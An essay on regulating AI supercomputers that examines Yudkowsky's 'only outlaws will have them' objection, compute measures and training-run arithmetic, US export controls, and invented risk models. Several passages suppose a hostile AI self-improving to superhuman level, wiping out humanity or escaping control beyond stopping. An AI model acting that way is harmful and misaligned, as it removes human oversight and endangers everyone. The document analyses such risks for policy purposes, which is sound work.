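# Regulating Supercomputers for AI Research: The "Only Outlaws Will Have Them" Objection and the Cost of Uneven Access

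## What Yudkowsky argued in 2008, and how computing power is measured

Regulating supercomputers for AI research means limiting who may own, buy or use the most powerful computers, to slow or steer the development of advanced artificial intelligence. Governments restricted exports of fast computers for military reasons long before the concern was AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in California, spent about a page on regulating supercomputers because of AI in a book chapter on the dangers of the technology. He had a draft, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006), by the end of August 2006. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković included the finished chapter in their 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

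### The passage on supercomputers

In section 15.9, "Hardware", Yudkowsky asks what regulating supercomputers would achieve. His answer includes several claims that do not all support the same conclusion.

Yudkowsky would not rely on regulating supercomputers to keep AI from ever arriving, because "yesterday's supercomputer is tomorrow's laptop". A rule that names a fixed level of performance stops working once ordinary machines reach that level. This is an argument against permanent prevention, and it leaves open whether a rule could delay AI by ten years.

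Yudkowsky then gives what he calls the standard reply to any such proposal: "when nanocomputers are outlawed, only outlaws will have nanocomputers". The sentence copies the American gun-rights slogan. A nanocomputer is a hypothetical computer built at molecular scale. The example comes from a story he has just told, in which a benign consortium of governments develops molecular nanotechnology (manufacturing that places individual atoms) and averts all its physical dangers. Nanocomputers spread anyway, either because people get around the restrictions or because nobody imposed any, and then someone uses one to build a hostile AI by brute force.

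Yudkowsky does not name anyone who gave the standard reply, but it probably came from the nanotechnology debate. Reynolds (2001), in *Environmental Regulation of Nanotechnology*, printed guidelines that grew out of a 1999 workshop of the Foresight Institute, a Silicon Valley foundation. The participants granted that a completely effective ban could in theory avoid the risks, but argued that a ban that was 99.99% effective would leave development to the 0.01% who evaded it. Their argument depended on a premise that Reynolds states explicitly, that nanotechnology research needs no large or specialised infrastructure, so suppression would only push it into rogue nations. The same guidelines also recommend keeping the capacity to develop molecular manufacturing, where possible, in the hands of responsible actors who have accepted the guidelines. So the people who feared that a ban would benefit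 outlaws did not object to the capacity being unevenly held, as long as responsible people held it.

Yudkowsky uses the slogan to place a burden of argument on whoever proposes a restriction, who has to show that "the supposed benefits of reduced distribution outweigh the inevitable risks of uneven distribution". Distribution is reduced when fewer people and organisations hold powerful computers, and uneven when some hold them while others cannot. The holders need not be criminals, since a licensed company or a favoured state has the same advantage over everyone else as an evader who bought chips on the black market. His wording is loaded, because he calls the benefits "supposed" and the risks "inevitable" without arguing separately for either adjective. But it is fair to ask for the comparison, and it is more demanding than the slogan because both sides have to say how large their effect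 is.

Yudkowsky himself would not argue for restricting the use of supercomputers for AI research, because he thought the benefit was dubious and expected the entire AI community to fight the proposal "tooth and nail". He offered no evidence for that political prediction. If a proposal somehow got through, he would not spend much effort opposing it either, because he did not expect "the good guys" to need the supercomputers of their day. By the good guys he meant people working on what he called Friendly AI, an AI that does not want to hurt anyone. He thought that problem required understanding and that brute force would not help.

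Yudkowsky concedes that he can imagine rules that do control a small set of extremely expensive machines, a point the slogan tends to obscure. But he doubts that controlling them would matter, because computers are everywhere, even in wristwatches and dishwashers. Efforts against nuclear proliferation concentrate on plutonium and enriched uranium, which are scarce, whereas the raw material of AI is already in every home. He asks the reader to imagine that small lumps of enriched uranium had powered the world's cars and ships before the physicist Leo Szilard first thought of the chain reaction. In this picture, only missing knowledge stands between humanity and the danger, because no large, visible installation is needed.

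This is the most testable claim on the page, because it depends on how much computation a dangerous AI needs. If a wristwatch is enough, or even a few thousand desktop machines, then controlling supercomputers would do little to prevent it. If it takes a machine that only a handful of organisations can build, the comparison with uranium starts to support regulation.

### Why more computing power worried him anyway

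Yudkowsky was cool towards supercomputer rules, but he still thought hardware could do harm. He rejected the common view that big computers are what make AI possible, and suggested that outsiders talk about hardware because its progress is easy to plot on a graph. He argued instead that hardware trades off against understanding, so that as hardware improves, the minimum understanding researchers need to build an AI falls. Natural selection is his limiting case, since it produced intelligence with no understanding at all by using an enormous amount of computation.

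More computing power makes it easier to get some AI working by combining techniques that nobody properly understands, but Yudkowsky saw no obvious reason why it would make the result friendly. He considered it acceptable to fail at both building AI and making it friendly, or to succeed at both, but unacceptable to build AI and fail to make it friendly. More computing power makes that last outcome easier, so in section 15.12 of *Global Catastrophic Risks* he counted any technology that increases available computing power as "a net negative". He also gave a joke version of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In his version, the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months.

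Together, the two passages contain the beginnings of a case for restriction that Yudkowsky did not make. If more computing power is bad on balance, then slowing its growth or keeping it from most people is good, leaving aside the downsides of doing so. In Section 15.9, he avoids this conclusion largely by judging the rule as a way to stop AI permanently. But in Section 15.12, he tells readers to stop thinking in terms of developing or not developing a technology, and to ask how much they can realistically speed it up or slow it down. By that standard, a supercomputer rule that only delays AI is at least worth considering.

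### Unanimous, majoritarian and local strategies

Much of the reason he did not take it up is in section 15.11, where he sorts plans for reducing a risk by how many people have to cooperate.

A unanimous strategy fails catastrophically if even a single party or a small group defects. Yudkowsky considers such strategies unworkable, though people keep proposing them. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large body, such as a legislature or the United Nations, to act in a particular way, but it can survive a minority who refuse. It sometimes works if its supporters have decades and are prepared to devote their lives to it. A local strategy needs only enough will, talent and funding in one place to complete a specific task. Yudkowsky remarks that raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but vastly easier than bringing about global political change.

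He then applies the scheme to technology. Speeding up a desirable technology is a local strategy. Slowing down a dangerous one is a majoritarian strategy, which is difficult, and halting it altogether tends to require a unanimous strategy, which is impossible.

How much a single evader matters depends on how much damage one group can do with AI. Suppose a rule keeps large computers away from 99 out of every 100 groups that would have used them carelessly. If the hundredth group can do only limited damage, the rule has mostly succeeded. Yudkowsky describes this as roughly the human situation before nuclear and biological weapons, when most people cooperated and those who did not could cause harm but no global catastrophe. If the hundredth group can build something that ends civilisation, and nothing else can stop it, the rule has failed even though it stopped the other 99. He compares this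 second case to dealing cards from a deck, where the ace of clubs comes up sooner or later. A rule that slows the dealing still has some value because it postpones the ace, but he does not pursue this point. In his view, legislation cannot change which case applies, because that is a fact about AI.

He himself thought a third situation was most likely, in which the first AI to pass some threshold settles the outcome for everyone. For example, it might improve itself to superhuman level within weeks, before any rival does. A hostile AI in that position could wipe out humanity, and a friendly one could prevent hostile ones from appearing. Safety then becomes a local task, but an extremely hard one, because somebody has to get it right on the first try and before anyone less careful finishes.

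In that situation, a restriction that binds only careful groups is about the worst rule possible, while one that binds only careless groups could be excellent. Yudkowsky could be indifferent to uneven distribution only because he assumed that careful groups would not need the restricted machines. That assumption has held up poorly, because large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and AI agents, owe much of their ability to the amount of computation that goes into them, and researchers who want to build a safe one need big machines too. Yudkowsky later came to support strict limits on private clusters.

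### Chips, clusters and training runs

Most AI computation runs on specialised chips, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many multiplications and additions at the same time. Computing power is usually measured in equivalents of the H100, a chip that the American designer NVIDIA (2022) announced in spring 2022. Other chips with the same total performance as a thousand H100s count as a thousand H100-equivalents. According to NVIDIA's specification sheet, the full-size H100 draws up to 700 watts, and servers hold four or eight of them.

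An AI supercomputer, or cluster, is a large group of chips with links fast enough for all of them to work on one task. The links matter nearly as much as the chips. H100s in the same server can exchange data at 900 gigabytes per second, but data moving between servers has to cross a slower network. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), congestion alone can make a job on a 512-GPU cluster two to three times slower when it is spread over randomly chosen servers. A thousand H100s in a thousand offices are therefore a poor substitute for a thousand in one hall, so a regulator has reason to ask how many chips someone has linked as well as how many they own.

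A training run is the computation that produces a model. The cluster feeds the model a vast amount of text, split into small pieces called tokens, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to improve its predictions. The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers it requires, measured in FLOP. The speed of a machine is the number of these operations it performs each second, measured in FLOP per second.

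For a standard language model the total is easy to estimate. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. The backward pass, the stage that works out how to change each parameter, costs about twice as much as the forward pass, so the whole comes to three times two:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23. The largest model in the same list, Google's PaLM, took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, eight times as much. Newer models often use only some of their parameters for each token, and then only those go into the formula. The formula also leaves out the operations that relate tokens to one another. These made up about 2% of the total in the pretraining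 run that the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes.

A chip has several rated speeds, depending partly on the precision of the numbers it processes. An H100 reaches 67 trillion FLOP per second on 64-bit numbers, which are preferred in traditional scientific computing, and far more on the 16-bit numbers that usually suffice for AI. NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion for 16-bit numbers, but that figure assumes sparsity, a technique that doubles the rated speed by exploiting a regular pattern of zeros in the model. Ordinary "dense" training does not benefit from sparsity, so its realistic ceiling is half the advertised figure, or 989 trillion.

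American export rules use a unit that takes precision into account. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced total processing performance, or TPP, after companies complained that the earlier rule never said what counted as an "operation". (The bureau is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export controls.) The definition is:

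TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. Each step counts as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the data sheet. Only dense speeds count, and if a chip supports several precisions, the highest result applies. For an H100 at 16 bits, the result is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. At 8 bits the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long, so the result is the same. The 2023 rule controlled chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, which a chip reaches at 300 trillion FLOP per second at 16 bits. An H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold.

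### The same training run on 8, 750 and 200,000 chips

A training run of 10^25 FLOP uses about thirty times as much compute as GPT-3 and four times as much as PaLM. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than this amount poses systemic risk. No cluster runs at its theoretical peak, since chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Model FLOPs utilisation is the share of the peak that goes into useful work. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, one H100 delivers about 396 trillion useful FLOP per second, and the run takes about 25 billion chip-seconds, or 800 chip-years. The table repeats the calculation for a lower and a higher utilisation.

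| H100s | At 20% utilisation | At 40% | At 56% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 200 years | 100 years | 72 years |
| 750 | 26 months | 13 months | 9 months |
| 200,000 | 70 hours | 35 hours | 25 hours |

Eight chips fill a single server, which a small firm can buy and easily hide. The middle row is close to a threshold in current American law. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a November 2026 rule that requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. That is about 760 H100s. The bottom row is a giant AI supercomputer whose chips alone can draw 140 megawatts. Yudkowsky's wristwatches and dishwashers are therefore irrelevant to a run of this size, and the machine that finishes it in a day and a half is the sort of large,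 visible installation he thought AI would not need.

The 40% is a convention, and real projects fall both above and below it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends aiming higher, and gives 46% for PaLM on 6,144 of Google's own chips. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 56% on 128 H100s, for a project of roughly 3 × 10^22 FLOP that took about five days. *Mecellem Models* (2026) reports a median of only 19 to 21% for Turkish legal models trained on up to 400 H100s at MareNostrum 5, a public supercomputer in Barcelona. Coordination also gets harder as clusters grow, so the bottom row of the table is probably the most optimistic. None of this changes a result by much more than a factor of two, while the step from one server to the giant cluster is a factor of 25,000.

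Useful computing power also depends on the chip. Pretraining in the *Beam Model Technical Report* ran at just 21% utilisation, but it used B300s, a newer NVIDIA chip with a dense peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP per second. At that rate, each chip performed about 470 trillion useful operations per second, more than an H100 does at 40% utilisation. A limit on the number of chips therefore allows more computing power with each new generation of hardware, unless the regulator counts in H100-equivalents or TPP.

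## When the "only outlaws" objection succeeds and when it fails

### From bumper stickers to encryption

The slogan that Yudkowsky adapted was about forty years old by then. In *Slogan*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2013) traced it to the 21 December 1967 issue of the *Tonawanda News*, a New York paper. A columnist wrote that a caller had asked where to buy bumper stickers reading "When guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have them".

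The reasoning is two centuries older than the sticker. In *Of Crimes and Punishments* (1764), the Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria wrote that laws against carrying arms disarm only people who were not going to commit the crime, because someone prepared to murder is unlikely to obey a lesser law. He added that such laws make things worse for the person attacked and better for the attacker. Thomas Jefferson copied the passage into a notebook, and according to Monticello's *Laws that forbid the carrying of arms...(Spurious Quotation)*, people sometimes credit him with it. Beccaria's version is better than the sticker's because it includes what the law-abiding lose.

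The programmer Philip Zimmermann brought the slogan into computing when he released PGP, a free program for encrypting email. His *PGP User's Guide* (Zimmermann, 1991) responded to a US Senate proposal that makers of secure communications equipment should give the government a way to read any message. "If privacy is outlawed, only outlaws will have privacy," he wrote. He then listed those who already had good cryptography: intelligence agencies, big arms and drug traffickers, defence contractors, oil companies and other corporate giants. Ordinary people and grassroots political organisations mostly did not have it. Only the traffickers on that list are outlaws in the usual sense, so Zimmermann was already complaining about what Yudkowsky later called uneven distribution.

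Zimmermann won. The US government investigated him for violating the Arms Export Control Act because PGP had spread around the world, but it dropped the investigation in early 1996. The export restrictions on strong cryptography collapsed in 2000, as Zimmermann (2021) recalls in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*. In *Why I Wrote PGP*, he explains that he wanted people to use encryption while it was still legal, because it is harder for a government to criminalise something popular.

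The "only outlaws" objection applied almost perfectly to encryption. Copying a program costs almost nothing, so no rule could keep PGP from people who wanted it, and anyone who gave it up immediately lost their own protection. An AI supercomputer can't be copied over the internet, but a trained model is a file, so a thief could get the product of a supercomputer without owning one.

### What the objection assumes

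Written out in full, the objection has four premises:

1. Some people will evade the rule.
2. Evaders can still get the restricted good.
3. Evaders are more dangerous than the people who comply.
4. Compliance removes something that protected people from the evaders.

The sticker mentions only the evaders and their guns, and leaves the reader to supply the rest of the argument. *If this bumper sticker were outlawed, would only outlaws own it?* (1985), a Christian Science Monitor column about the slogan's logic, shows why the missing parts matter. It points out that the police would still have guns, and that most gun-control groups wanted registration more than a ban. Both points are fair, but an opponent of gun control could accept them and still be worried. The column's best argument is a parody: if murder is outlawed, only outlaws will be murderers. That is essentially true, but nobody takes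 it as a reason to legalise murder.

The parody satisfies the first three premises. Some people murder despite the law, they can find the means, and they are more dangerous than people who obey. It fails on protection, because nobody would be safer if people who now obey the law committed murders too. So the existence of well-equipped, dangerous evaders shows only that a rule won't stop the most dangerous people. The rule makes matters worse only if it removes something that was holding those people back or makes them more dangerous.

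Armed citizens are said to deter criminals, and encryption is said to protect the user's own privacy. With AI supercomputers, careful developers would have to use large machines in some way that protects everyone else, such as finding and repairing security flaws before a hostile AI system exploits them. If careful groups can do without such machines, as Yudkowsky assumed, the slogan he quoted loses its most important premise.

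People who evade limits on compute may also get only part of what they want. Someone who wants a cluster of 100,000 chips may end up with 2,000, whereas someone who evades a gun ban has a whole gun. The best evidence on how much compute evaders get comes from the American controls on chip exports to China.

### McGinnis and "the worst nations"

In *Accelerating AI* (2010), the law professor John McGinnis applied the objection to AI at length, with mainly governments as the outlaws. He argued that because computing power is so central to military technology, regulating AI research would be impossible "without empowering the worst nations on earth".

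McGinnis was answering Bill Joy, the former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, who had called for the world to relinquish technologies that could lead to AI with general human abilities. McGinnis thought states were unlikely to give up such technology on their own. If the United States did, he argued, it would give rogue nations a greater incentive to develop AI and would weaken the country that he thought supplies the rest of the world with peace and security. This is his version of the lost protection, and readers who think less well of American power will find it less convincing.

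McGinnis thought a treaty would fail too, because nobody could verify it. A nuclear bomb takes relatively few technologies and a lot of infrastructure, yet the world had not persuaded Iran and North Korea to give up their programmes. There are many routes to advanced AI, and McGinnis wrote that the research "can be done in a garage" or by institutions no richer than colleges. Joy had suggested that scientists swear a kind of Hippocratic oath not to work on dangerous AI. McGinnis replied that many would refuse, that governments and industry would tempt or push the others to break it, and that even willing scientists could not predict which discoveries would advance AI.

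The garage example is out of date, because eight H100s would need about a century to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP. The argument about states still holds, because a government can build a large cluster and may be able to protect it from inspection. But it only counts against a country restricting only itself. An export control restricts the rival and leaves domestic developers free, so someone who accepts McGinnis's premises could consistently support one.

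McGinnis wanted the government to fund research into friendly AI instead of regulating, using panels of scientists as the National Institutes of Health does for medicine. He hoped AI from such a programme would "maintain a head start in calculating power" and help guard against less friendly systems. He therefore did not object to compute being unevenly distributed, provided the right people were ahead. The nanotechnology guidelines that Reynolds printed also allow uneven distribution on that condition.

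Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy's *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2015) surveys proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with general human-level abilities. They repeat McGinnis's point that AGI needs much less infrastructure than nuclear weapons and is harder to detect, and they warn that rules may fail if developers see them as a nuisance. They still support regulation in general, partly because states have regulated many other technologies internationally, and partly because they consider an AGI arms race one of the worst possible outcomes. They are much more critical of proposals to give up AGI altogether, and they discuss hardware limits under that heading. They know of no comparable general-purpose technology that the world has permanently given up. Like Yudkowsky, they judge hardware limits here by whether the limits could work permanently.

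### The case for fewer holders

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the most systematic argument for having dangerous capabilities in fewer hands. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and others have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

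Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. A few people, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

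Like Yudkowsky, Bostrom imagines Szilard making a different discovery. In Bostrom's version, a nuclear bomb takes only a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery. Banning physics research fails because the secret leaks or someone rediscovers it, and confiscating glass and batteries fails because they are everywhere. In reality, the materials for a bomb are scarce, and 73 years after Hiroshima only nine states had one. Bostrom concludes that restricting materials works well against some threats but is useless when the ingredients are already widespread in the economy.

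Where restriction is possible, fewer holders means fewer independent chances of disaster. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models this with two quantities. E is the number of entities able to use a civilisation-ending technology, and P is each one's chance of triggering it, on purpose or by accident. A limit on supercomputers lowers E, while safety conditions attached to a licence lower P. For simplicity, the model assumes that E and P stay constant and that no disaster can be stopped once triggered.

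Restricting a dangerous technology to a few users can also give everyone else time to prepare. Bostrom notes that such a technology may at first require specialised equipment, so that only a small group can use it, and this group could be screened for a few years. For biology, he suggests that a few closely monitored companies could sell DNA synthesis as a service, so that not everyone could buy a machine. The equivalent for AI would be to rent out computing power from a few monitored data centres. He argues that even if every possible technology will eventually arrive, protective ones should come before the destructive ones they guard against.

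It is less clear that having fewer holders would reduce racing. Bostrom imagines that the leaders of the Manhattan Project had calculated a 1% chance that a nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere, and that ten more years of study would have settled the question. They might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Hitler would, and such a race needs only two rivals. But two governments are easier to persuade than everyone in the apocalyptic residual.

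*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a game between two countries, one ahead of the other, that can each race to superintelligence or pause. The result depends on how each country weighs the chance of winning against the harm from a catastrophe. If both fear catastrophe enough, both pause out of self-interest. Under other assumptions, racing is the only stable outcome, or a pause is possible but hard to coordinate. In an asymmetric case, the leading country is frightened enough to pause even though it would probably win. The "only outlaws" objection applies here, because restraint by the more frightened country alone gives the other a chance to catch up. But where coordination is the obstacle, a limit on clusters that both countries could verify might be what they need.

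### An invented example

The numbers that follow are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. They are useful because they show which quantities decide the matter.

Suppose that 20 developers have AI supercomputers and that each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 avoid one is 0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times, or 81.8%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 18.2%. Now a government restricts the machines. Three developers get licences, and the safety conditions halve their risk to 0.5% each. Fifteen give up. Two evade the rule and carry on in secret, each with a chance p of causing a catastrophe. The overall risk is now:

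1 − 0.995³ × (1 − p)²

| Developers | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 20 at 1%, no rule | 18.2% |
| 3 licensed at 0.5%, 2 evaders at 3% | 7.3% |
| 3 licensed at 0.5%, 2 evaders at 8.9% | 18.2% |
| 3 licensed at 0.5%, 2 evaders at 10% | 20.2% |
| 3 licensed at 0.5%, 6 evaders at 3% | 17.9% |
| 3 licensed at 0.5%, 7 evaders at 3% | 20.4% |

The rule more than halves the risk if each evader is three times as dangerous as an ordinary developer used to be. It leaves the risk unchanged if each is almost nine times as dangerous, and increases it beyond that. If the risk from each evader stays at 3%, the rule still reduces the total risk with up to six evaders, but increases it with seven. When the total risk is 7.3%, licensed developers account for only about 1.5 points of it, so a government that wants to reduce it further should focus on catching evaders.

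The 20.2% supports the slogan only because of the assumption that the rule made the two evaders ten times as dangerous, raising the chance for each from 1% to 10%. If they had instead been reckless all along, at 10% each, and the other 18 had been at 1%, the risk without the rule would have been 32.4%, and the rule would have reduced it to 20.2%. When the chances are independent, removing some developers without changing the others always lowers the total risk, however dangerous the remaining ones are.

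A defender of the slogan therefore has to explain why a restriction would make evaders more dangerous. It might, because people running a secret project cannot easily bring in outside testers or admit to an accident, and they may hurry to finish before they are found. But they may also have fewer chips, which would tend to make the project less dangerous. It is not obvious how large either effect would be.

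The case for restriction is strongest if the developers' risks are independent. Suppose instead that all 20 developers use the same training method, which has an 18.2% chance of being lethal no matter who uses it and is otherwise safe. The overall risk is again 18.2%, but cutting the number of developers from 20 to five does not reduce it, because one developer using a lethal method is enough to cause a catastrophe. The rule can then help only by allowing more time to discover the flaw.

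Bostrom argues that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would misuse a technology, might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether it would take one person or thousands to devastate civilisation. If the required number is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning four orders of magnitude, halving the residual (a change of 0.3 orders of magnitude) prevents about 7.5% of the catastrophes that would otherwise have happened. So a restriction that leaves many capable evaders may reduce the risk by much less than it reduces the number of people who could misuse the technology.

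The value of delay is easier to show if the number of developers stays the same. Suppose a rule holds all 20 back for five years, and safety research reduces each developer's risk by a tenth every year. Each developer's risk falls from 1% to 0.59%, and the overall risk falls from 18.2% to 11.2%. The risk falls this way only if safety research can continue during the delay. A rule that also takes large machines away from safety researchers loses some of that benefit.

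### When the balance between developers matters

Now suppose that careful developers also protect everyone else, and that safety depends on their outweighing the reckless ones. Of the original 20 developers, 18 are careful and two are reckless. The rule licenses three of the careful ones, the other 15 comply and leave, and the two reckless ones evade the rule. The rule has removed three quarters of the developers but raised the reckless share from a tenth to two fifths.

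In the situation that Yudkowsky thought most likely, the first sufficiently powerful AI settles the outcome for everyone. If all the developers are equally likely to build it first, the chance that a careful one does so falls from 90% to 60%. The slogan is most persuasive in this case, and it holds even if the evaders are no worse than before.

But the ratio counts developers, and computing power is probably closer to what matters. If evasion leaves each reckless developer with a sixth of the compute it had before, the two together have a third as much as one licensed developer, and the balance returns to 9:1. It also returns to 9:1 if the licensed developers expand sixfold and the evaders keep all their compute. If the evaders lose more than five sixths of their compute, the careful side ends up further ahead than before the rule. Smuggling chips one server at a time is a poor way to keep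 up, but a hostile state with its own chip factories could do much better.

Whether the ratio or the total matters depends largely on whether defence works. In computer security, attackers and defenders search the same software for the same flaws, and defenders with more computing power can find and fix many of them first. McGinnis's argument about war is also about relative strength. But Bostrom describes a case in which five semi-skilled people working for a year could make a biological agent that kills billions from a single release. Eighteen careful laboratories would not cancel out two reckless ones unless they had a vaccine or some other defence ready, and each extra laboratory able to make the agent would add to the danger. An AI that escapes control and cannot be stopped afterwards would be like the pathogen. The objection is therefore strong when careful developers can block or repair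 the harm reckless ones do, and much weaker when a single failure anywhere cannot be undone.

The same large cluster might help its owner defend against hackers and also carry some risk of producing an AI that nobody can control. Someone who opposes a limit because of hackers and someone who supports it because of uncontrollable AI may agree about the limit's effects and disagree only about which danger is larger.

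### The price of concentrated power

Neither calculation counts what the three licensed developers might do with their position. They would share a technology that everyone else wants, and the government that grants the licences would have power over them. This cost exists even if nobody evades the rule, so it needs a term of its own. A restriction is worth having if:

(risk before − risk after) × loss from a catastrophe > cost of concentrated power + benefits given up

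If the loss from a catastrophe is 100, the left side is 10.9 in the example with evaders at 3%, because the risk falls by 10.9 percentage points. Suppose the rule also creates a 5% chance that a company or a government uses its advantage to entrench itself permanently, and that this would be half as bad as the catastrophe. The expected loss from entrenchment is then 2.5. Ignoring the benefits given up, the rule is still worth having, but it now breaks even when evaders are at 7.5% instead of 8.9%. A reader who thinks permanent tyranny is more likely than this, or as bad as extinction, can easily reach the opposite conclusion.

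Bostrom recognises the problem at the global level. A world government strong enough to stop every dangerous project would be a single point of failure, and if a bad enough ideology took hold there, political progress might end permanently. He says almost nothing more about such drawbacks, but warns readers not to infer from this that he considers them weak. Uneven access does milder harm to universities, small firms and most countries well before anyone becomes a tyrant.

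### Who should have to prove the case

Yudkowsky expected anyone proposing a restriction to show that its benefits outweigh its risks. Right-to-compute laws in some American states now impose a similar duty on the government. A respectable argument for this is that a restriction's drawbacks are immediate and fairly certain, while the disaster it is meant to prevent may never come. Beccaria condemned legislators who would give up a thousand real advantages for fear of an imaginary or trifling harm, and compared them to someone who would take fire away from people in case they get burnt.

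Fire is an easy case because people can learn from burns, and a society that allows too much fire notices and makes rules. A society can't learn this way from a catastrophe that kills everyone or leaves nobody able to correct the mistake. Bostrom argues that waiting for clear evidence may also fail in practice. The danger of nuclear war was undisputed for decades, yet the world achieved only limited disarmament. With a new technology, the danger might become obvious only shortly before the last moment for action, or after it.

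In physics, people who wanted to go ahead have sometimes accepted the burden of proof. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, started up, physicists put upper bounds on the chance that it would destroy the Earth. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000) reports bounds between 1 in 100,000 and 2 in 100 billion over its ten-year lifetime, depending on how cautious the assumptions were. With six billion people alive, the weakest bound allows for 60,000 expected deaths and the strongest for about 0.1, so it matters a great deal which bound counts as proof of safety. During the Second World War, if the reports are accurate, the physicist Arthur Compton treated 3 in a million as roughly the highest acceptable risk for the atomic bomb project. The 1% risk in the invented example is more than three thousand times higher.

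No one can calculate a comparable bound for AI, and even a careful calculation can be wrong. In 1954 American scientists predicted that a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, would release about six megatons of energy, and at most eight. It released 15, because they had assumed that one type of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's estimate of a risk is really an estimate on the condition that the expert's argument is sound. The full risk is:

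P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an argument implies that the danger from unrestricted supercomputers is one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the danger is 10%. The total risk is then about one in a thousand, nearly all of it from the possibility of a mistake. Opponents of restriction would therefore find it very hard to show that the risk is negligible. The possibility of a mistake also makes supporters' confident forecasts suspect, including any claim that a rule will leave only two evaders. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses a 15% estimate for the chance of a catastrophic outcome from superintelligence, and acknowledges significant model uncertainty in the studies behind it.

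Irreversible harm is therefore a good reason to stop assuming that unrestricted computing needs no defence. It does not justify every restriction, because a permanent concentration of power would be irreversible too. The most important consideration should be how easily each side's mistake could be undone. A limit on very large clusters that expires after five years, and leaves careful researchers with access, can be repealed if it proves unnecessary. Its supporters should have to show that large machines matter and that the limit will keep them from most reckless developers, but they should not have to prove that a catastrophe is coming. A permanent rule that gives a few companies or one government control over advanced AI needs a much stronger case. An opponent who uses the slogan against either rule should explain what protection would be lost, or why evaders would become more dangerous.

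## Supercomputer export controls from the Cold War to 2006

When Yudkowsky wrote his page on supercomputers, the United States had been restricting computer exports for decades, solely to keep access uneven. Because these controls did not restrict American users, much of the "only outlaws" objection does not apply to them. The part that still applies is that rivals might get the machines anyway or build their own.

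### CoCom and the agreement with Japan

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep Western technology from strengthening the Soviet bloc's armed forces. Its members met in Paris, kept a common list of restricted goods and could block one another's exports, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for the US Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006).

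Until the mid-1980s the controls covered nearly every computer sold to a communist country, but they were never a complete ban. The Ford administration let Control Data Corporation sell several large machines to the Soviet oil and gas industries, according to the Stanford University study *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995). The Carter and Reagan administrations cancelled similar sales after the invasion of Afghanistan.

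Such broad controls became impossible to enforce once factories around the world were making millions of personal computers. *Allies Agree to Restrict Computer Sales to East Bloc* (Getler, 1984) reported that the NATO allies and Japan had agreed to tighten controls on large computers and lift them on many desktop models. In January 1985 the US Commerce Department stopped controlling machines such as the IBM PC-XT.

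By then Japanese firms were also building supercomputers, so American controls alone could no longer stop a buyer from getting one. In 1984 the American and Japanese governments agreed to coordinate their sales. They first worked from an unpublished list of the ten or so fastest models, and manufacturers complained that decisions were arbitrary. In June 1991 they replaced the list with a threshold, defining a supercomputer as any machine above 195 million theoretical operations per second. *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater* identified the main concern as the development of nuclear weapons and missiles.

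A buyer in a less trusted country could still get a supercomputer by accepting safeguards. These might include 24-hour surveillance, software that recorded what the machine was doing, and limits on who could use it.

### MTOPS and a threshold that kept moving

MTOPS was the unit for a measure called composite theoretical performance. To calculate it, a licensing officer adjusted each processor's rate of operations for the length of the numbers, then combined the rates, allowing for the efficiency lost when processors work together. For scientific calculations, one MTOPS was roughly a million FLOP per second. The measure depended only on the hardware, so the officer could calculate it without running any program.

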